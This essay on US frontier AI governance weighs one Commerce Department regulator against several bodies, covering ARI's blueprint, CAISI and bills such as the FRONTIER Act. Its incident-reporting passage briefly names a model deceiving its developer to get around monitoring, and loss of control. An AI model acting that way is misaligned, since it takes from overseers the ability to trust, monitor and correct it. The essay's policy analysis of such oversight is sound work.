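# One regulator or several: dividing standards-setting, assurance and transparency for frontier AI in the United States

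## The three functions and who performs them today

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that wants to oversee their safety practices has to decide what those practices must achieve, check that developers achieve it, and stay informed about what developers are doing. The United States has not settled who in the federal government should do this work. One authority could do all of it, with the Department of Commerce the usual candidate, or several federal bodies could divide it.

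In early December 2026 Congress had several bills before it and had passed none. In April Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. The White House then considered, for the first time under the current administration, a government review of the most capable models before release. By June the proposal had been reduced to a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that by the summer California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws and the three leading developers had each published a blueprint for a federal one. The White House had also held back some releases.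 In late September it issued another executive order together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Federal officials therefore already influence which models are released and when, but no statute assigns anyone that role.

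### One risk, followed through the functions

Standards-setting means deciding what a developer's safety practices must achieve. Most current proposals apply the standards to a safety framework, the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

Assurance means testing models and inspecting practices to check whether a developer meets the standards. Compliance assurance checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and adequacy assurance judges whether that framework is good enough.

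The transparency function is to receive, protect and publish the information that developers must disclose. Enforcement happens when an authority finds that a developer broke a duty and fines it, sanctions it in another way, or asks a court to do so. The legal power to do any of this is called penalty authority.

An example makes the three functions easier to tell apart. Suppose a developer is partway through training a model that can already find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them.

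The standard-setter does most of its work before this happens. It has decided that every framework must cover offensive cyber capability, and that the developer must state how it will test for the capability, why those tests are sufficient, which result will require it to act, and when it will notify the federal government.

An examiner doing compliance assurance takes the developer's framework as given and checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised and responded as promised when a result crossed a threshold. The examiner needs both to test the model, which can reveal that it crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and to inspect the company, which can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

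A developer can pass that examination even if its model is dangerous. For example, its framework might set the threshold at a fully autonomous attack on a well-defended network, when the model can already give a mediocre criminal a working exploit. The developer would have kept all its commitments, but they were too weak. Adequacy assurance is meant to catch this problem. The remedy is usually a better standard, so the assessors need to report what they find to whoever writes the standards.

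None of this works if the government learns about the model too late. Information can reach it through the notice to federal authorities, security incident reports, whistleblower complaints and the test results published at release. Some office has to receive this information, decide how much to make public and keep the rest secure, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help attackers. Enforcement is needed only if the developer skipped the tests, lied about them or released the model in breach of its duties.

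The federal government already has an arrangement of sorts for AI cyber risk, divided among several agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, design a voluntary framework around that designation. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse that collects software flaws and coordinates their repair.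 The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

The current arrangement leaves large gaps in these functions. The NSA's threshold sorts models into two groups but places no duty on developers whose models fall into the higher group, so it isn't a safety standard in the sense above. With no federal standard in force, nobody can check whether a framework meets one. There is also nothing to enforce, because a clause in the order rules out reading its scheme for frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review window is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems gives attackers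 a target.

### ARI's blueprint

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's own proposal from August 2026, most explicitly treats the three functions as separable. It would apply only to the very few developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle, because better algorithms may let later models reach the same capability with less computation. The regime would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

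ARI's complaint about existing law is that a developer can satisfy it with a weak framework. The state statutes oblige developers to publish one, and ARI holds that no law yet requires the practices in it to be adequate. Under the blueprint the government would therefore set minimum standards for five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
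- the automation of AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including foreign influence operations
- autonomy, which covers misalignment and loss of control

The regulator could add a sixth but could not remove any of the existing five. It would revise the standards periodically, drawing on developers' published commitments, government technical analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. Developers would have a say in the standards but would not write them. Technical requirements might loosen as safety science improves, but they could never give the public a smaller margin of safety than in the previous cycle.

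On assurance, ARI proposes that the government do all the examining at first because, it says, no healthy market of private examiners exists. Each developer would have a standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. If enough capacity appears, government-accredited private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) could later take over some of the work. In a second phase, the government and one IVO would both examine each developer for each kind of risk. In a third, two IVOs would do the main examinations, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, while federal examiners would keep a share of the work to stay competent.

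ARI would delegate only compliance assurance, and never adequacy assurance, on the ground that judging whether a framework is sufficient also shapes the next set of rules. This distinction is useful for any allocation of powers, because many bodies could check conduct against a published text, while deciding that the text is too weak comes close to making law.

Under the transparency part, developers would file confidential quarterly reports on only one subject, the automation of their own AI research. They would also report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI based this on the Securities and Exchange Commission's system, in which public companies file quarterly accounts and prompt notices of major events. The reports would be based on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI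 outputs that a human examined. The government would publish an aggregate report each year. Developers would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

ARI would limit the quarterly filings to AI systems that do AI research mainly because these systems could accelerate progress toward every other danger on the list, perhaps faster than any cycle of standards and examinations can follow. Companies also hold the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Under this limit, the model with the cyber capability would not appear in a filing merely because it is good at hacking. The government would learn of it through the notification rule in the developer's framework, incident reports, published test results or its own examinations.

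ARI lists the parties that would perform these functions as government, covered developers and private verifiers. It mostly writes of "the regulator" in the singular, but near the end it says the functions may sit within a single authority, such as the Commerce Department, or be "divided among several federal bodies". It adds that the authority to penalise a developer comes from a statute in either case. For assurance alone, ARI says a single entity could do the work, perhaps with the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, or Commerce could lead with help from agencies in other departments. The shorter statement of principles that preceded the blueprint also called for "one or more designated federal agencies" to levy penalties.

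ARI does not argue for either design, which is understandable in a document meant to win support for the functions themselves. Its blueprint still bears on the choice indirectly, because it ties the functions closely together. Examiners' findings inform the next standards, a quarterly filing can trigger an examination, and an examination can lead to stricter reporting duties. Under one authority, these would be handovers between offices, but if several bodies hold the functions, Congress would have to provide for each handover between agencies.

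### CAISI, the nearest thing to an incumbent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closest of any federal body to performing these functions across several kinds of risk. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was also part of NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, according to NIST.

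In autumn 2026 the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the center changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate.

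CAISI works mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, as MeriTalk recounted in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the center later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Under the terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators can test models before release and again afterwards. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can also test capabilities the safeguards would block. Tests can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased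 models.

That is a substantial record of testing, but it covers only part of what assurance requires. CAISI measures what models can do. Its published duties do not include inspecting whether a company follows its safety framework, and it has no binding standard for judging a framework inadequate. It helps industry develop voluntary standards, and it receives a good deal of information in confidence. The Congressional Research Service observed that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

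Neither CAISI nor NIST is a regulator, and neither can write binding rules for developers, compel them to submit models, or fine those that refuse. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include serving as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center could still supply a regulator with technical evidence. In ARI's blueprint, CAISI provides technical assistance and analysis, while another body holds the binding authority.

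The center's place within Commerce is not firmly settled. In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science office director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Because the account relies on unnamed officials and describes only a plan, it is weak evidence about how well Commerce and the White House work together. But it shows how easily the executive branch can rearrange a testing body whose duties Congress has not set in statute.

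### Three choices inside "one agency or many"

The law professors Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman have argued that choosing between one agency and many involves several questions, and that governments reorganise badly because they treat them as one. *Reorganizing Government* (2019) sets out the argument at book length, building on their article *Functional Government in 3-D* (2013).

An agency has a subject, such as air pollution, and one or more functions, such as setting standards, issuing permits, monitoring compliance or enforcing rules. Several agencies can work on the same subject with little duplication if they perform different functions. The United States Geological Survey, for example, produces research that regulators rely on but does not regulate.

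Each function involves three choices. The first is whether to centralise or decentralise authority, both between federal and state governments and among bodies at the same level of government. The second is whether authority overlaps, so that two bodies may do the same task, or is distinct, so that each has its own. The third is whether bodies must coordinate, through a duty to consult or seek approval, or can act independently.

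Whether to centralise agencies, how much their duties should overlap and how they should coordinate are separate choices. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department because, his administration complained, they overlapped and failed to coordinate. Camacho and Glicksman pointed out that the new department would have had four divisions whose responsibilities still seemed to overlap, and that merging agencies does not by itself make them work together. Redrawing the six agencies' duties could have reduced the duplication without a merger.

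Each way of dividing authority among regulators has benefits and drawbacks. *A Better Approach to Factoring Federalism Considerations into Regulatory Strategies* credits overlapping authority with providing a safety net when one regulator fails to act and making it harder for an industry to control every regulator it faces. It also lists the drawbacks of overlap, which are higher costs for everyone, conflicting demands, and the danger that each regulator will wait for the other to act. Coordination pools expertise and harmonises rules, but it takes time and encourages groupthink. Independent bodies avoid those problems and may compete usefully, but their policies may conflict. Centralised authority brings expertise and uniform rules, while decentralised authority leaves room for experiment, as when California tries a stricter emissions rule and other states later copy it.

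Congress can allocate authority differently for each function, as it did to some extent in the Clean Air Act, so calling the whole Act centralised or decentralised would mean little. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone sets national limits on how much pollution the air may contain. States and the EPA coordinate on the plans for meeting those limits, which states write and the EPA must approve. Their enforcement powers overlap, since both can enforce the plans. For some sources of pollution, a state may set stricter standards than the federal ones without needing approval.

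The same categories apply to Executive Order 14409. The power to designate a covered model is distinct, because only the NSA's director holds it, and coordinated, because the director must consult the National Cyber Director and CISA, among others. Three agencies share the design of the voluntary framework, so that task is decentralised. Testing for cyber capability overlaps, because the NSA has its classified benchmark and CAISI runs its own evaluations. ARI's blueprint also mixes categories. In its second phase, the government and a private examiner would deliberately duplicate each other's compliance work, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Adequacy assurance would stay with the government alone.

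A federal statute for frontier AI could therefore give one body the sole power to write standards and require it to consult the NSA on cyber risks. It could also let two bodies test the same model, send every confidential filing to one secure office, and leave decisions about penalties to another body. Whether each arrangement suits its function matters more than whether the overall design counts as consolidated or divided.

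Camacho and Glicksman tentatively suggest that the case for centralising and coordinating is likely to be strongest for certain kinds of research, for distributing information and for funding. They often find coordination persuasive for standards-setting too, but lean toward several bodies acting independently for implementation and enforcement. Applied to frontier AI, this would favour pooling disclosures and technical research while keeping some separation in enforcement. The inference is weak, partly because many of their examples come from environmental law, where states know local conditions that federal regulators do not. It isn't obvious that states have a similar advantage in overseeing a handful of developers whose models are used everywhere. Camacho and Glicksman also argue from cases rather than measuring outcomes, and insist that the right answer depends on context. They have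 a firm view on California's emissions rules, but concede in The Regulatory Review's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* (2019) that people with different priorities might reach a different assessment.

The same choices also arise inside a single agency. In 1993 the EPA consolidated enforcement powers from five of its offices into one, without changing its jurisdiction or the law it administered. A Commerce Department with all three functions would face similar decisions, starting with whether the people who test a model should report to the people who wrote the standard.

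## The case for one authority in the Commerce Department

People who test models learn things that people who write standards need to know. If both groups work in one authority, testers may need only a meeting to share a finding in enough confidential detail to improve a rule. Two separate agencies would need the legal power to share trade secrets, a secure channel, and managers on both sides who agree that the finding matters. Developers release new models every few months, so a slow handover can produce a rule about a model that is no longer in use.

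The same reasoning applies to disclosures. An incident report may show that an approved practice doesn't work, and similar reports from different developers may show that the standard itself is at fault. An office that reads every report is well placed to notice this pattern. If one agency receives the reports and another receives the test results, each has only part of the evidence.

Expertise is also scarce. Few people can judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen or evade its developer's controls, and the developers employ many of them. Three agencies would need three such teams, or would have to share one. A single team could plausibly cover such a small industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent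 than a private market of assessors built from scratch. The paper discusses a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. It warns that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. That is a reason to pool a small budget rather than split it, although underfunding a single office would weaken every function at once.

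A single authority would appeal to developers because they would register once, work from one definition of a reportable incident and get one interpretation of the rules. With several regulators, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) could trigger several reporting deadlines under different definitions while engineers were still finding out what had happened.

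Congressional sponsors make a similar argument about the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed a frontier AI bill in July 2026 to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that supporters of an earlier draft hoped a single federal baseline would reduce fragmentation. These arguments don't show that one agency is needed, because Congress could write a single national rulebook and still have three federal bodies administer it.

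The last argument for a single authority is that Congress would know whom to hold responsible. If a model caused a disaster after passing its assessments, Congress would want to know whether the rules were too weak, the assessor was careless or somebody ignored a warning. The head of a single authority would have to answer for all of these at a hearing and couldn't blame another agency. Officials who expect such a hearing have a reason to fix weaknesses beforehand.

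Even the sponsors don't want everything to depend on one office, though. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, negotiated the earlier draft with Obernolte. *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026), published by her office, defends letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard alongside the federal Attorney General, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". Trahan's office supports concentrating the rules, the oversight of assessors and the incoming reports, but spreading out the power to sue. None of the Commerce-centred bills described below has become law, so the benefits of a single authority remain predictions.

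### From several possible homes to Commerce

Commerce was one of several possible overseers in an early proposal from four senators. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for limiting extreme risks from frontier models, which they defined as help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. They suggested that oversight could go to a new body to coordinate existing agencies, an existing department such as Commerce or Energy, or a new agency.

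Each option had advantages. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear expertise. A coordinating body could draw on every department without transferring staff, and a new agency would have no earlier mission. Commerce has NIST's measurement scientists and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips. In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose Commerce. Their bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S.5616), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

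The next major attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had helped persuade her, according to LawAI, a legal research group. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft's provisions on CAISI borrowed from a longstanding bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

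CAISI would have become the regime's lead administrator. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, it would have developed voluntary standards, evaluated AI systems, licensed the IVOs and received their audits. Developers would also have sent it their incident reports, ordinarily within 15 days. One kind of IVO would have provided both compliance and adequacy assurance for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Trahan's office explained that the Secretary of Commerce, rather than CAISI, could issue binding rules to set minimum quality standards and update key definitions.

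The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and allowed it to charge fees to IVOs and large developers. CAISI could have hired technical experts at salaries above the ordinary federal pay scale.

Trahan's office justified the use of private assessors by saying that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same methods as the labs. That may be right, but it is in some tension with the argument that expertise is scarce and should be concentrated in one authority. IVOs would recruit from the same small pool as CAISI, and CAISI would still need people good enough to tell a competent IVO from a poor one.

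In July the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte introduced this bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July with Trahan, Franklin and three other cosponsors. The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the science committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as still "a visibility bill at heart", now with an emergency power and a narrower override of state law.

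The bill also moved responsibility for the regime from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the reports. The sponsors' summary gives CAISI no role. The change has some merit, because developers that volunteer their unreleased models to CAISI might be warier if the same people could write rules against them. But the new office would start without CAISI's experienced evaluators, who are much of the reason for choosing Commerce.

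### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A very large one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

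The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These would have to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds at which a developer treats a capability as a possible catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them
- how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it internally
- how it secures model weights and responds to incidents
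- how it uses outside parties to assess its risks and safeguards

The Under Secretary would review these requirements at least once a year and update them where necessary. Rules for licensing IVOs are due by the same deadline, as are criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

One restriction weakens the argument that a single office would learn as it goes. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds that determine who is covered, but could not lower them. Even if the office saw that models below the computing threshold were becoming dangerous, it would have to wait for Congress to act.

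Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework within a year of enactment or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model, including the results of its risk assessments. The developer could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the public version, but the Under Secretary would get the full text.

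Other information would go to the Under Secretary in confidence. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Such incidents are unauthorised access to model weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The Under Secretary would have to review every report.

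However, the bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports and the summaries on internal use. This would give states a check on a passive federal office, but it could put copies of very sensitive documents in fifty more offices.

For compliance assurance, each large developer would hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a federal licence. Its payment couldn't depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

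The IVOs would provide adequacy assurance only for the very large developers. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will keep pace with new models and how it will prescribe corrections. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licences.

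A very large developer would choose its own IVO and retain it for continuous assessment, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO might go easy on a client it wants to keep. Apart from conflict-of-interest rules, the bill's main protection is that an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer fail to act. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems in writing. The threat of lawsuits would add little, because licensed IVOs would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

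An IVO would apply the statutory test of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The test sets no ceiling on the risk, so a model with enormous expected medical benefits could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Two competent IVOs could also weigh the same model differently. ARI would keep such judgements inside government, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have private bodies make them in each case, using methods the Under Secretary had approved beforehand.

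For the model that can write working exploits, the yearly audit would find nothing wrong, and the IVO would have to catch the weak threshold. The IVO must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

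If the model changed between reports and the IVO decided its earlier approval no longer held, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The developer's full response would reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after that. If the IVO judged that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

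The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check the IVO's findings or whether the developer had made the corrections. At the next yearly review, the weak threshold could lead to a new minimum requirement for every large developer. Supporters of one authority want this kind of feedback, and the July bill gives one official all the powers needed for it.

It doesn't oblige the official to do so. The duty to review the rules each year doesn't mention the assessments or the incident reports. The developer's obligations are also looser than the timetable suggests. The developer has to answer the IVO's recommendations, but the list of penalized violations doesn't clearly include refusing to carry them out. The Under Secretary might be able to fix this by regulation, because the IVO rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

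The July bill also assigns the government no testing of its own except in an emergency. The Under Secretary writes rules, licenses assessors and reads what they submit. This requires a smaller staff than direct testing would, but the office would depend on others for evidence unless it worked closely with CAISI.

### An office created in one line

The July bill assigns all this work to an office but does little to establish it. The Under Secretary first appears in the definitions, as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes nine sections, none of which authorises appropriations or special hiring, although the June draft authorised both. The bill lets the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of running the developer register.

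An office without the staff to process licence applications could delay adequacy assurance indefinitely. The duty to retain an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. Frameworks and compliance audits start about a year after enactment, whether or not the office has any staff. Until the duty to retain an IVO begins, developers would face only the compliance audits.

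If money were the only issue, I think this omission would weaken the case for one authority less than it first appears to. Even with an authorisation, Congress would still have to fund the office through an appropriations act, and the Secretary could lend it staff from elsewhere in the department in the meantime. The omission is also easy to repair, since the same sponsors had written suitable funding and pay provisions a month earlier. The July text has other signs of haste. It refers several times to lettered subsections of its definitions, which are numbered paragraphs. A divided design would face the same problem in each body, since each would need its own money and specialists.

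These answers don't fully meet the objection. Paying salaries that compete with the labs' usually takes a specific grant from Congress, and borrowed staff can't be expected to write three sets of technical rules in 180 days while setting up a secure reporting system. The method of appointment is also a weakness, because Commerce's under secretaries normally need Senate confirmation and this one would not. Senators would lose their best chance to question a nominee before he or she took office. A Secretary who disliked the regime could also leave the office small without repealing anything. The recent plan to move CAISI's senior officials to the White House suggests that this worry is realistic.

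The July bill, as written, would be a poor way to build a single regulator, but its flaws don't weaken the argument for consolidation. A better version would give the office its own funding, hiring powers and a deadline for issuing the first IVO licence, and would specify its relationship with CAISI.

### The proposals of late 2026

Four later proposals also build on Commerce. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that same week. Maloy is a Republican, so theirs was the only bipartisan proposal of the three from Congress.

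Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared these three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that all of them would create a new regulator in Commerce, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and in whether a developer needs permission to release a model. The table adds the July bill and Anthropic's draft for comparison.

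| Proposal | Who sets standards | Who tests | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Private auditors check compliance; licensed IVOs judge adequacy | The Under Secretary, with copies to state attorneys general who opt in |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | IVOs | The new Commerce regulator |
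| Schiff's MONITOR Act | The new Commerce regulator, through a licensing system | IVOs | The new Commerce regulator |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy's SAFE AI Act draft | The federal government, with CAISI able to limit growth in capabilities | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Commerce |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Congress fixes the level of risk at which the government may block a model | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce | Commerce, within 72 hours if evaluators find an imminent risk |

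A few of these entries are inferences from the regulator's role. An office that runs evaluations or licenses models has to see the results, so Commerce would presumably receive the reports under the three congressional proposals. The MONITOR Act's regulator would also need some standard for deciding which models to approve.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Under it, a regulator could collect strong evidence that a practice is unsafe and still have no standard to tighten. Much of the case for consolidation depends on using findings to write the next set of rules, so the case is weaker when the rules aren't binding.

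Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. That would make responsibility much clearer, since the regulator would have approved every such model on the market. It would also make the regulator's capacity more important. A slow office under the July bill would read its reports late, while a slow licensing office would either delay releases or approve models it hadn't properly examined. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The MONITOR Act relies on IVOs to do the evaluations.

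The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest towards having the regulator do the work itself. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before a developer deployed them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a developer to keep its models' capability growth within set bounds and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

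When the three sponsors released their outline in November, Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft applies that principle more fully than its rivals do, and placing evaluators in each leading lab seems feasible because there are only about five. The plan would still need many more skilled evaluators than CAISI can hire on $15 million a year. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. For over a year, the Secretary could therefore stop a model without the new system of evaluations to inform that decision.

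Anthropic's draft gives Commerce the smallest role. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarised Politico's account, evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Registration may be much weaker than the July bill's licence, which an IVO gets only after the Under Secretary approves its methods and can lose for poor work. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected policies the company had openly advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July bill and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

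Most of these proposals depend on private assessors, who may be in demand before any federal licence exists. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The firms that developers hire will have an advantage when a regulator starts licensing IVOs, and the regulator may find it hard to turn away firms that the labs already use.

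All of these texts put the regulator in Commerce, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that choice than it looks, because CAISI was already there and several of the drafters were improving an existing plan for Commerce. The Great American AI Act took its CAISI provisions from an older bill, the July FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, and Trahan then revised the July bill. The Romney group did compare the alternatives, but in 2024, before the NSA had a formal role in deciding which models count as dangerous.

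## The case for dividing the functions among several bodies

Officials who write a safety standard have an interest in it looking successful. Suppose a developer sets a weak threshold for a model that can write working exploits, and the minimum requirements allow it. Examiners doing an honest adequacy assessment would have to report that the rule itself had failed. They would find that harder if they shared a boss and a budget with the officials who wrote the rule than if they worked for another agency.

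This conflict mostly affects adequacy assurance. In compliance assurance, an examiner who finds that a company skipped a test embarrasses the company but nobody in government. The conflict is therefore a good reason to keep adequacy judgements away from the people who wrote the standard, but a weaker reason to move every inspection to another agency.

A related argument is that the body that tests models should not also penalize their developers. CAISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. An engineer who now tells an evaluator where a safeguard is weak would probably consult a lawyer first if the evaluator could fine the company. Outsiders might also discount an alarming test result from an office that was trying to use it to win a case. Congress could require developers to give evaluators access to their models, but that wouldn't make engineers more candid.

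The last argument is that expertise on the threats is already spread across departments. An evaluator has to know how warheads work to judge whether a model's advice on building one would work. The Energy Department has that knowledge, most of which is classified. Its 17 National Laboratories had more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told senators in July 2026 that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts and should use all of them to test models before release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

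This argument is compatible with the claim that AI expertise is too scarce to split among agencies, because the two concern different people. Engineers who can draw out a model's full abilities are scarce and can work on any kind of risk, while a weapons designer's knowledge is useful for one kind and is hard to move out of a secure laboratory. A single AI office could still borrow such specialists, as CAISI does through its TRAINS Taskforce. Expertise is therefore a reason to spread some of the testing among agencies, but it has little bearing on who should receive incident reports.

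Proposals for dividing oversight differ in what they separate. Some give each function to its own body. Others assign particular risks or powers to the departments with the relevant expertise, or put a private regulator under a federal overseer.

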